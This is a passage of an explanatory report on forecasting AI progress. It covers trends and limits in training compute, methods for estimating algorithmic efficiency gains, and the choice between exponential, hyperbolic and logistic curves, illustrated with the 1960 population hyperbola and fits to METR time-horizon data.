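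In *AI and Compute*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser (2022) estimated what it would cost to continue the 3.4-month trend. Their trend line reached about 9 × 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2021, which would have cost over $450 million at Google's cloud prices. The cost of the largest run would have passed that of the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) in May 2023 and the US gross domestic product in June 2026. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would pass GDP only 11 months later, in May 2027. By the end of 2025, a single model would have needed every AI chip in every data centre for three years. Having ten times as many chips would have delayed this limit by only a year.

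The dates move so little because growth at this pace soon makes up for large errors in prices or chip numbers. Lohn and Musser could therefore use very rough inputs to conclude that the trend would break within two or three years at the latest. They thought it might already have broken, because GPT-3 lay well below the line.

The trend's projection can be checked against GPT-4, released in March 2023. Multiplying AlexNet's 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP by 300,000 gives about 1.5 × 10^23 for AlphaGo Zero. (Lyzhov's ratio of 1.5 between GPT-3 and AlphaGo Zero implies 2.1 × 10^23.) The 65 months from October 2017 to March 2023 contain 19.1 doublings, a factor of about 570,000, which gives a projection of about 9 × 10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10^25, so the projection is more than 4,000 times too high.

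A forecaster who started from Lohn and Musser's line instead of from AlphaGo Zero would have projected about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly 80 times too high. The fixed line was much more accurate in this case than the random walk, which assumes that compute will stay as far above the line as AlphaGo Zero was, but both forecasts used a slope that was far too steep.

A prediction interval would have shown how uncertain the forecast was, but it would have been too wide to be useful. With five years of data and a lead time of 5.4 years, the random-walk formula gives a standard deviation of about 3.3K. Because K is estimated from only five steps, a 95% interval extends about 9.3K in each direction. It would have included GPT-4's training compute only if K was at least 0.9, which means typical yearly shocks of a factor of 2.5. With K at 0.9, the interval spans more than seven orders of magnitude.

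More models and more years of data would have helped. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI finds that training compute grew 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x a year for the top 10. Extending these rates from GPT-3 to March 2023 gives about 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP, and GPT-4's training compute lies between the two. This hindcast was easier because its lead time was under three years. Epoch AI also ran it in 2024, when the outcome was already known.

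### Spending, price and run length

Lohn and Musser's argument worked because they looked behind the trend at what someone would have to pay for. The simplest split is

training compute = spending × operations per dollar

Spending here means the cost of using the chips for the length of the run, so a longer run costs more. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, shows training costs growing 3.5x a year and chip performance per dollar growing 1.49x a year since 2023. Multiplying the two rates gives 5.2x a year, close to the 5x a year that Epoch AI finds for the training compute of frontier language models since 2020. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that spending grew more slowly over a longer period, at 2.4x a year since 2016, with a 95% interval from 2.0x to 3.1x.

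Run length can be separated out by counting the purchase price of the chips instead of the cost of using them:

training compute = value of chips × speed per dollar × run length × utilisation

Epoch AI found that training runs among the top 10 models have lengthened by 1.53x a year since 2018, while the number of chips grew 1.69x a year and the speed of each chip 1.41x. For compute to grow 5x a year while chip speed per dollar grows 1.49x and run length 1.53x, the value of the chips in a run has to grow about 2.2x a year. This figure is rough because the rates cover different periods.

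Of these factors, run length will probably reach its limit first. A 100-day run that lengthens by 1.53x a year becomes a year-long run after three years, and by then a rival could start later on better hardware and finish first. If a developer has to finish by a fixed date and keeps the same chips throughout, and available computing capacity grows at a continuous rate g, the number of operations in a run that starts L years before the deadline is proportional to L × e^(−gL). This is largest when L = 1/g. Without the lengthening of runs, growth of 5x a year becomes 3.3x, so g is 1.19 and the best run length is about ten months. If algorithms also improve by 3x a year and the developer can't adopt the improvements mid-run, the best length falls to about five months. Once runs stop lengthening, training compute grows 3.3x a year instead of 5x unless developers buy chips faster to make up the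 difference.

Money is the next limit. If costs grow 3.5x a year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost over $500 billion in five years. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that investment in AI infrastructure was already approaching $1 trillion a year, and argued that continued scaling would require construction to speed up, which would take dramatic economic changes.

The supply of chips is growing more slowly than training compute. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In 2025 the bottlenecks were advanced packaging, which joins chips together, and high-bandwidth memory, which supplies them with data. If the world's stock of AI chips also grows 2.5x a year while the computing capacity used for a training run grows 3.3x, the run's share of the stock rises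 by about a third each year. If runs stop getting longer and training compute still grows 5x a year, that share doubles every year and would go from 10% to 100% in a little over three years.

Power supply and construction time limit how much computing one site can provide. The largest data centres are approaching a gigawatt, enough power for about a million US homes, and a site of that size takes about two years to build. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and expects Meta's Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. The capacity of the largest site would then grow about 2.2x a year, so sustaining growth of 3.3x a year would require a bigger site than any now known or a training run spread over several sites.

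### Missing data at the frontier

Epoch AI estimates that training compute is currently growing 5x a year, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. In July 2026, the largest training run it knew of was still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, although xAI had released that model a year earlier. Epoch AI had no larger estimate for any closed frontier model of 2026. The recent end of the trend is therefore based on few, uncertain data points.

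With these estimates missing, training compute may have kept growing or slowed down. Epoch AI has concluded that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, OpenAI's earlier and larger model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, many observers found GPT-4.5 disappointing when it came out in February 2025, at a time when companies reportedly doubted the returns from larger training runs. So a company's newest model is not always its largest, and growth in training compute can pause while models' abilities still improve.

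The hardware for continued growth exists. Extending the trend from Grok 4 to November 2026 gives about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Assuming roughly 10^15 operations a second per H100 and one-third utilisation, Colossus 2 could perform that many operations in about 100 days. It is not publicly known whether any developer has used that much compute on one model.

### Trends against constraints

A forecaster can extend the trend in compute directly or estimate how much compute the available money, chips and power will allow. Extending the trend from Grok 4 in mid-2025 at 5x a year gives 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP in mid-2030. If training runs stop getting longer, growth falls to 3.3x a year and the result is about 2 × 10^29. If the largest run can grow only as fast as chip sales, at 2.5x a year, the result is 5 × 10^28, about a thirtieth of the trend projection.

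On its trends page, Epoch AI writes that growth in compute and costs appears set to continue through 2030, but in its May 2026 analysis it stresses how much faster construction would have to go for that to happen. To project the number of large models by 2030, Epoch AI built conservative and aggressive scenarios around its median, partly by varying the investment in the largest training run. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) found that effective compute could reach about a million times GPT-4's within expected limits on cost and hardware.

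A constraint sets an upper limit on a trend, but actual growth can stay far below that limit for years. Lohn and Musser were right that the 3.4-month trend could not last, but they were much less successful in describing what would replace it. They expected developers to rely more on better algorithms and specialised applications, and thought it improbable that anyone would soon spend as much on one model as on the search for the Higgs boson. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later reported slower growth at the start of the decade, but training compute still rose 4x to 5x a year.

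The ceilings are also forecasts, since chip sales, investment and prices have trends of their own. Growth in new chip capacity, for example, fell from 6x to 2.5x a year within a short time. Constraints are most informative over the next two years or so, because most of the data centres that will open by then are already planned or under construction. Beyond that, they are probably best used to limit the upper end of a trend-based interval and shift its centre down. A forecaster who expects growth of 2.5x a year would place the trend's mid-2030 value almost four years later.

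## How an algorithmic-progress trend is built

Algorithmic progress can't be counted the way training compute can. Observing it directly would mean training a model with 2012 methods on a current budget, and almost nobody pays for such a run. Researchers instead infer it in four main ways, which give central estimates from 1.7x to nearly 60x a year.

### Retraining to a fixed score

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, chose a level of performance and measured how much compute newer designs needed to reach it. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, the target was AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. A network reached the target when the correct label was among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the images. Hernandez and Brown trained later networks, mostly from public code, and calculated

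compute = operations per image × images per pass × passes needed to reach the target

Six networks held the efficiency record in turn, starting with AlexNet in 2012. GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, MobileNet 11 times less, two versions of ShuffleNet 21 and 25 times less, and EfficientNet, in 2019, 44 times less. EfficientNet made 22 times fewer passes through the images and used half as many operations per pass. Over the seven years, the compute needed halved about every 16 months on average, a 1.7x improvement each year.

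This method has the cleanest data of the four, because the researchers count the compute themselves and every network learns from the same images. Small training choices still affect the estimate. AlexNet trained for 90 passes through the images but had almost reached its final accuracy after 62. If its developers had stopped there, the measured efficiency gain would have been 30x instead of 44x, and the halving time would have been less than two months longer. A smoother learning-rate schedule often raised a newer network's measured efficiency two- to fourfold.

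The choice of task makes a larger difference. For machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold efficiency gain in three years, which means the compute required halved about every six months. They thought their method underestimates progress because it leaves out gains made before a model first reached the target, such as AlexNet's own advantage over earlier methods. Ajeya Cotra nevertheless used the 16-month figure as a starting point in the 2020 Biological Anchors forecast.

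### Regression with a time term

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, relied mainly on published results instead of retraining old models. They began with a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's loss to its size and the amount of training data. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the law is

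L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its dataset grow. Ho and colleagues let these terms also shrink with time. Their preferred version leaves out E, which their data could not pin down:

L = (A/N^α) × e^(−pt) + (B/D^β) × e^(−qt)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date. A model with N parameters in year t has the same first term as a model with N × e^(pt/α) parameters in the reference year, so its effective size grows at a rate of p/α a year. Its effective data grow at q/β. Since training compute is about 6ND, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is the sum,

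p/α + q/β

and the halving time is ln 2 divided by this sum.

The dataset covered more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. Only 231 had all the necessary information, and the main analysis kept at most three models from any one paper. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the formula by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from a fit to the others. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), which is equivalent to 2.7x per year (1.8x to 6.3x).

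Pooling the ten best versions barely moved the central estimate, to 7.8 months, but widened the interval to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. The fast end corresponds to 256x a year. Formulas that predict the data about equally well can therefore give very different estimates of how much of the improvement comes from algorithms.

### Separating compute from time

The disagreement arises because compute and algorithms improved together. A simplified model shows the problem. Suppose a performance score P rises with the logarithm of compute C and also with time:

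P = k ln C + st

At a fixed score, the compute needed falls at the continuous rate s/k. Now suppose that every developer increases compute at the same rate h, so that ln C = ht. The score then follows

P = (kh + s)t

The data reveal only the total slope S = kh + s. Many combinations of k and s fit equally well, and the rate of algorithmic progress depends on which one the forecaster picks:

s/k = S/k − h

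If compute has a weak effect on performance (a small k), most of the improvement must come from better algorithms. To separate the two effects, the forecaster needs models from the same period that used different amounts of compute. More years of data do not help if compute keeps growing at the same rate.

Such models exist, but they often differ in their algorithms too. If the developers with the best methods also have the largest budgets, a regression attributes some of their skill to compute, overestimating k and underestimating algorithmic progress. If developers with small budgets have better methods, the error goes the other way. Parker Whitfill raised this objection in a 2025 note. Anson Ho, the 2024 study's lead author, calls it potentially devastating in a personal review of the field, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026). He says the true growth rate could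 be as low as a ninth of the study's estimate.

Ho and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that the effects of compute and algorithms were hard to separate. They also warned about the study's most quoted number, a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2014 and 2023, which comes from extending the yearly rate over nine years. No comparison in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. When they fitted only the models that were not Transformers (the design behind current language models), the central estimate of the time for efficiency to double stayed near nine months, but the uncertainty interval included no progress.

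### Inference from benchmark scores

In their 2025 paper on combining benchmarks, Ho and colleagues tried to get around the problem by estimating k separately. They used three families of Meta's openly released Llama models. The four models within each family share their data and training methods but differ in size, so differences in their scores should reflect compute alone. For each model the researchers wrote

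capability = k ln C + b

where b stands for the quality of the algorithms. Capability is the score behind the ECI, on the paper's original scale.

The average k was 0.168. With k fixed, they calculated b for the other models. They left out models known to have learned from a larger model's outputs, and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of about 6 (e^(0.297/0.168)) a year.

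The weak point is that k is estimated from only twelve models. The first two Llama families gave k values of 0.18 and 0.20, which imply progress of 5x and 4x a year. Llama 3.1 gave 0.12, which implies 20x a year. Ho and colleagues could not explain the low value and were suspicious of it, but saw no strong reason to drop it. Across the families, their intervals for annual progress run from 1x to 50x.

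The result of the formula S/k − h is very sensitive to k. S, the total yearly rise in frontier capability, is 0.55 units. The central estimates imply that compute grew about 4.5x a year, so h is 1.5. Algorithmic progress is then 3.5x a year if k is 0.20 and 22x if k is 0.12. Changing k by less than a factor of two therefore changes the yearly multiple by a factor of about six.

### The cost of catching up

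Another method is to fix a score and find the model that had reached it with the least training compute at each date. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team did this in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). This method requires no estimate of k. It measures catch-up, which is how quickly the training compute needed for an ability falls after a model first shows it.

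Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released between 2023 and 2025. He set a threshold at every five points of the index. For each threshold, he listed the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute. The median slope was 16x a year. A mean of the logarithmic slopes, with weights Scher chose by judgement, gave 57x a year.

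The slopes at single thresholds range from 2x to 30,000x a year. The highest is at the 45-point threshold, which Grok 3 reached first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about a week later with far less compute. Scher notes that algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week. Without this threshold, the weighted mean falls from 57x to about 25x. The 60x in the title therefore depends heavily on one threshold, and the median is a better summary.

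Selecting the models with the lowest estimated compute also turns errors in those estimates into apparent progress. Suppose 20 models are equally efficient and nine in ten of the estimates are within a factor of three of the truth. The lowest of the 20 estimates will typically be about 3.5 times too low. As more models come out, the lowest estimate falls even if efficiency hasn't improved. An early version of Scher's analysis gave 200x a year because of a few mistaken estimates, which he then corrected.

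Scher's estimate, which also takes other studies into account, is 20x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had scored 65.9 in September 2025 after training with about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so he used the 20x estimate to forecast that some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP within a year. A fair test of the forecast would use scores from the 2025 version of the index, because its benchmarks change over time.

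| Method | What it holds fixed | Data | Progress per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining (Hernandez and Brown) | Accuracy on one image test, and the training images | Six record-setting networks, 2012–2019 | 1.7x | 16 months |
| Regression with a time term (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | Loss on standard texts | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7x (1.8–6.3x) | 8.4 months |
| Benchmark scores (Ho and colleagues, 2025) | A capability score, with the effect of compute taken from Llama models | Frontier models, and twelve Llama models for k | 6x (1–50x) | 4.6 months |
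| Catch-up cost (MIRI) | A score on a benchmark index | Cheapest models at each threshold, 2023–2025 | 16x to 57x | 2 to 3 months |

### Easy and hard targets

Some of the spread comes from how difficult the target is. In an appendix to *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated the halving time at several levels of image-recognition accuracy. It was 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, 6.7 months at 80%, 5.4 months at 84% and 0.67 months at 88%. The last figure would mean about 250,000x progress a year.

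Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains why estimates of algorithmic progress depend on the performance target. Old methods can reach an easy target with somewhat more compute, so better algorithms seem to contribute little. An old method may level off before it reaches a hard target, however much compute it uses. The new method's advantage is then unlimited, and the estimate mostly reflects which target the researcher chose.

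Rates also differ between fields. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model*, a forecasting tool, starts from the nine-month halving time for image recognition (2.5x a year, with an 80% interval from 1.8x to 6x). It then applies a separate multiplier for other kinds of AI, where progress may be faster or slower.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues looked for the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain. They replaced modern components of a small Transformer with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most innovations gave a gain of less than 2x. All the tested changes since the LSTM, the leading design before the Transformer, together gave 7.9x, compared with 21.7x if the separate gains are multiplied.

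They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. The avoidable part of the loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.093) for the Transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The Transformer's advantage grows as C^0.39, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 2.4.

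When algorithms have different exponents, measured progress depends on which old algorithm is the reference. If compute grows 4.1x a year, the rounded exponents imply that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by about 70% a year. Gundlach and colleagues put it at 63%. Larger training runs produce this growth without any new ideas. The same series of models shows no progress when ordinary Transformers are the reference. The series' one further innovation, activating only part of the network for each token, gives a constant advantage of about 2x.

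These results imply a total gain of 3,360x since 2012, or 2.1x a year, when extended to the compute of notable models in 2023, about 10^22 FLOP. The switch to the Transformer accounts for 352x, a better balance between model size and training data for 3.7x, and everything else for 2.6x. At 10^16 FLOP, the total may be only 20x, or 1.3x a year. Gundlach and colleagues compare their total with the earlier 22,000x, but that figure covers only the years from 2014, so it is fairer to compare the yearly rates, 2.1x against nearly 3x.

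These results depend on a long extrapolation, since the largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP. If the gap between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger than measured, the total gain becomes 485x or 35,860x. The yearly gain varies much less, from 1.8x to 2.6x. Better tuning might also have helped the LSTMs, which few people have tried to scale. The exact totals are therefore doubtful, but the experiments are good evidence that some gains depend on scale.

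Forecasters count part of the same gain twice if they use a scaling law fitted to Transformers and then add algorithmic progress measured against LSTMs. The scaling law already includes Transformers' steeper improvement with compute.

### Data, distillation and the frontier

Better training data can also reduce the compute a model needs. Hernandez and Brown excluded this source of progress by using the same images throughout. The language-model studies include it, because developers moved from raw web text to filtered and partly synthetic data. In his 2026 review, Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. Progress of 10x a year would make the newer model a million times more efficient, yet the two designs look fairly similar. He thinks better data and gains that depend on scale both explain part of this discrepancy, but he isn't sure they explain all of it.

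Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can look like especially fast progress. DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute, an apparent gain of more than 30x that leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Developers with access to the larger model can save compute this way when reproducing an existing ability, but not when trying to surpass the best existing model, because they have no better model to distill. Scher counts distilled models because he wants to know how quickly others can catch up, while the 2025 benchmark study drops them where it can identify them.

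Catch-up estimates can also miss costs that have moved from training to use. Scher checked his result with two Chinese models. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B after 7.5 months with about a tenth of the training compute, a pace of roughly 40x a year. But the newer model reasons at length before answering and produces so many more tokens that it costs more to run. Newer models may also have had more training aimed at the benchmarks.

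For these reasons, 16x a year is probably too high for progress at the frontier. It is more useful for estimating how soon a smaller developer could afford an ability that only the largest companies have today.

### One yearly multiple

Agreement between some estimates can make the rate seem better established than it is. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists halving times of 8 months from the 2024 regression on language-model loss, 6 months from a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and 7½ months from the falling price of using open models. These estimates concern different quantities, so their agreement is weak evidence for a common rate.

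Ho's best guess in the 2026 review, the newest broad estimate, is about 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. It includes post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or to reason. When reasoning training first appeared, it improved results on some benchmarks by roughly as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. Companies publish too little about the compute they use for post-training for anyone to fit a trend to it.

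A constant yearly multiple also implies steady progress, but actual progress may have been much less regular. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the logarithmic gain to the switch to the Transformer. If rare changes of this kind drive progress, the record since 2012 contains only one or two of them, far too few to estimate how often they occur.

The total rate of improvement is known much more precisely than the share due to algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier capability rises by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. If compute keeps growing at its past rate, a forecaster can extrapolate the total rate without separating the contributions of compute and algorithms. The separation matters if compute growth changes, though perhaps less than the range from 1x to 50x suggests.

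Suppose growth in compute falls from 4.5x to 2.5x a year, the recent pace of AI chip sales. In the simplified model, capability growth falls by k × (ln 4.5 − ln 2.5), or about 0.59k. With a k of 0.20, it drops from 0.55 to 0.43 units a year, and with a k of 0.12 it drops to 0.48. The forecasts are similar even though these two values of k imply very different rates of algorithmic progress, 3.5x and 22x a year. If compute stopped growing, the forecasts would be further apart, at 0.25 and 0.37. Both calculations assume that algorithms would keep improving at the same pace. If new methods help mainly at larger scales, as the Transformer did, slower growth in compute would also reduce the gains from algorithms, and capability would grow more slowly than these figures imply.

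## Choosing the shape of the curve

Curves for steady, accelerating and slowing growth often fit a short record about equally well. Their forecast dates for reaching the threshold can differ by years, or one curve may reach it while another never does.

### Three families of curves

Forecasters mostly choose between exponential, hyperbolic and logistic curves, which rest on different assumptions about the causes of growth. In the table, y is the quantity and t is time.

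| Curve | Formula | Growth rate | Assumption about causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | y = y₀ e^(gt) | g, constant | Growth is proportional to the current level, as when a company reinvests a fixed share of its income |
| Hyperbolic | y = K/(t_s − t)^k | k/(t_s − t), rising without limit | Growth makes further growth easier, as when more people produce more inventions, which support still more people |
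| Logistic | y = L/(1 + e^(−g(t − t_m))) | g(1 − y/L), falling to zero | Growth uses up something limited, such as customers who have not yet bought a product |

The hyperbola reaches infinity at the date t_s. When k is 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into the time before t_s. The logistic curve has a ceiling, L, and reaches half of it at t_m.

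Far below its ceiling, a logistic curve is almost exponential. Once the quantity has reached a share s of the ceiling, the exponential that matched it at the start is 1/(1 − s) times as high. The two curves differ by 11% at 10% of the ceiling, and by 1% at 1% of the ceiling. A forecaster would therefore have to detect a difference of about 10% to tell a ceiling ten times the current level from one a hundred times that level. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from about half the central estimate to more than twice it. With errors that large, a forecaster could detect the ceiling only once the quantity was about one doubling below it.

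In 2025, while preparing *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, the forecasting group AI Futures Project fitted a logistic curve to AI scores on RE-Bench, METR's test of machine-learning research engineering. It wanted to estimate when a model would reach 1.5, the group's estimate of the best human's score. The group set the curve's ceiling at 2.0 by judgement and found that ceilings between 1.75 and 2.25 gave similar dates. A critic, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, instead fitted the ceiling to the data and got a curve on which scores had almost stopped rising. With a ceiling of 1.4, the curve would never have reached 1.5. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the group defended setting the ceiling by judgement, but it dropped RE-Bench from its next forecasting model.

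A visible slowdown may not last. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites optical photolithography, which prints circuits on chips with light. Its performance seemed to level off, but the flattening was temporary. The paper's review of the evidence concludes that short stretches of a technology's record can look like S-curves, while the long-run record for the whole field stays close to exponential. A single product generation can approach its limit before another design takes over, so a logistic fit to that generation would give a ceiling that does not apply to the next.

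### The population forecast for 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois fitted world population with a hyperbola that reaches infinity on 13 November 2026.

They started from a theory about causes. In most species, a larger population means more competition for food and space, so growth slows and follows a logistic curve. People can communicate and cooperate, and von Foerster and his colleagues supposed that larger numbers would therefore make life easier and growth faster. They let the growth rate rise with the population, N:

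growth rate = aN^(1/k)

This leads to the hyperbola N = K/(t_s − t)^k. They collected 24 estimates of world population over almost two thousand years, leaving out any that seemed to copy another. A least-squares fit gave k = 0.990 ± 0.009, K = 179 billion ± 14 billion, and t_s = 2026.87 ± 5.5 years. The population estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve.

Von Foerster and his colleagues thought they could predict the date to within about ten years because it lay only 4% beyond the period covered by their data. But measured in doublings of the population rather than in years, the forecast went infinitely far beyond the data. Their margin of error of 5.5 years also assumed that the population would stay on a hyperbola, so it covered uncertainty about the curve's constants but not about its shape.

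Sources disagree about when the population diverged from the curve. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the evident divergence to the late 1970s. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the formula did better than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and the population began to fall behind it around 1993. As late as 1987, Umpleby published an item in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

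The two dates are compatible if one refers to the growth rate and the other to the level. In the formula, the growth rate is 0.99/(2026.87 − t), which gives 1.5% for 1960 and 2% for 1977. Actual growth peaked in the early 1960s, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026). It reached a little over 2%, then fell below the formula's rate by the late 1970s. But because the population had grown faster than the formula in the 1960s, it stayed above the curve until about 1993, some thirty years after growth had begun to slow.

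The gap then widened quickly. The formula gives 6.9 billion people for 2000, when the actual population was about 6.1 billion, and 10.9 billion for 2010, when it was about 7 billion. For March 2026 it gives roughly 270 billion. The actual population was 8.3 billion, according to Hektoen International (2026), which also cites a United Nations projection that population will peak at 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

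A fall in the birth rate changed the outcome. Von Foerster and his colleagues had estimated that holding the population constant would require cutting the birth rate to about half its level at the time. According to IBTimes UK, it is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. No one could have predicted this fall from the 24 population estimates.

Refitting the curve would not necessarily have exposed the problem. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) finds that a hyperbola reaching infinity in 2030 describes world population from about 1700 to 2000, but not before. That date is only about three years from the 1960 estimate, despite four more decades of data. A forecaster could have taken this stability as a sign that the forecast was reliable, even though the population was already leaving the curve. The same paper also fits a curve in which population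 peaks instead of reaching infinity.

### Accelerating growth in information technology

Technologies can also grow faster than exponentially for a long time. *Superexponential long-term trends in information technology*, a 2011 paper by Nagy, Farmer and two colleagues, reports such growth. *What Next?*, a 1999 set of research goals for computing, described a century of progress in the field as apparently accelerating, but warned that exponential growth cannot continue forever.

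Exponential trends forecast well in the research group's later work on costs. Farmer and Lafond cite the 2011 paper but assume a constant average growth rate in their own model. The later results can be consistent with the 2011 paper if growth accelerates slowly, because a short record then looks straight on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a growth rate rises by 0.0025 every year. Over twenty years, the quantity differs by at most 13% from a straight line drawn on that scale between its first and last values. Over a century, the largest difference is a factor of 23, because the gap on the logarithmic scale grows with the square of the record's length.

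A long record makes curvature easier to see, but it often has to combine different technologies, so the choice of performance measure matters. *Discovering a Regularity* (2019), a study of eight centuries of small arms, objects that research on exponential and superexponential trends generally assumes a measure of performance in advance, though some fields may not have one. The study selects its own model by how well it fits the data. If a forecaster tries several measures and curves, some combination may fit well by chance.

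### Four shapes for METR's time horizons

In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) examined how much the choice of curve matters for AI time horizons. METR estimates the time horizons first and then the trend, while Moss estimated everything in a single statistical model. In it, each AI model has an ability, and each task has a difficulty that depends partly on how long the task takes a person. Difficulty also has a random part, because some tasks of the same length are harder than others. A given increase in ability multiplies the time horizon by a fixed factor, so if ability rises linearly over time, the time horizon grows exponentially.

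Moss let ability follow four shapes over time. The first was a straight line. The second, a quadratic, allowed progress to accelerate steadily, and the third, a power law, allowed it to accelerate or slow down. The fourth was an S-curve with a ceiling on ability, and therefore on the logarithm of the time horizon.

To compare the shapes, Moss estimated how well each would predict a result left out of the fit. The score is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that a shape gives to the results that occurred. The four totals differed by at most about 6 points, which Moss treats as a tie, and the predicted probabilities of success were almost equally accurate. The many attempts at individual tasks are less informative about the shape than you might expect from their number, because they mainly help to estimate each model's ability, while the shape depends on far fewer models and release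 dates.

The forecasts differed much more than the scores did. The table gives the average date when each shape reaches a 50% time horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Shape of ability over time | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
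| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| S-curve with a ceiling | Almost never | Almost never |

The three shapes that keep rising give average dates within ten months of each other for a one-month time horizon, but their dates for a 125-year horizon span 31 months. Going from one month to 125 years takes about 10.6 doublings. These take 46 months on the straight line and 25 months on the quadratic, or 4.4 and 2.4 months per doubling. The straight line's rate is close to Moss's estimated doubling time of 4.3 months.

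The intervals do not include uncertainty about the shape of the curve. For 125 years, the straight line's interval starts in June 2031, a year after the power law's average date and eighteen months after the quadratic's. A forecaster who fitted only the straight line would have given less than a 2.5% chance of reaching 125 years by either of those dates. Moss also warns that all the intervals are too narrow, because the analysis treats the human times as exactly known.

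Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. In this kind of analysis, a researcher starts with a range of plausible dates and revises it using the data. The range for the date of infinity barely changed, so the data provided almost no information about it. Von Foerster and his colleagues had obtained a seemingly precise date because their longer record closely followed one hyperbola, but the trend did not continue along that curve.

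The power law could have described growth slower than exponential, but Moss found that faster-than-exponential growth fitted the data better. The S-curve still fitted because it allows growth to slow after the data end.

Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's time-horizon paper, replied that Moss had used only the newer set of measurements, although METR has data back to GPT-2 in 2019. He thought the other shapes would fit the earlier trend poorly, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit best over the whole period. When Moss added the older models, the scores came even closer together, to within about 3 points, but the longer record has a visible kink that a single smooth curve can't follow closely.

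The kink suggests that the apparent acceleration may be a single switch from a slower exponential to a faster one, and METR's shorter doubling times for recent years are consistent with this. The time horizon would then keep growing at the new rate, whereas a quadratic fitted to the same models would continue to accelerate. Moss did not test a line with a break in it.

### The argument for unlimited time horizons

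Since the data leave the shape open, some forecasters rely on an argument about where the time horizon must end up. It has four steps:

1. Developers will eventually build an AI system that is better than people at tasks of every length.
2. Such a system will have an unlimited time horizon, because no task that people can do will be too long for it.
3. Developers will reach this point at a finite date, with a finite amount of effective compute.
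4. Exponential growth never reaches infinity at a finite date, so the time horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

The last step follows from the other three, but the second is disputable. Titotal objected that a task with an infinite time horizon would take a person infinitely long, and that even a thousand-year task would require superintelligence. The AI Futures Project answers that a time horizon measures human working time, not absolute difficulty, so an AI system needs only to succeed at whatever people can do, within a time limit that grows with the length of the task.

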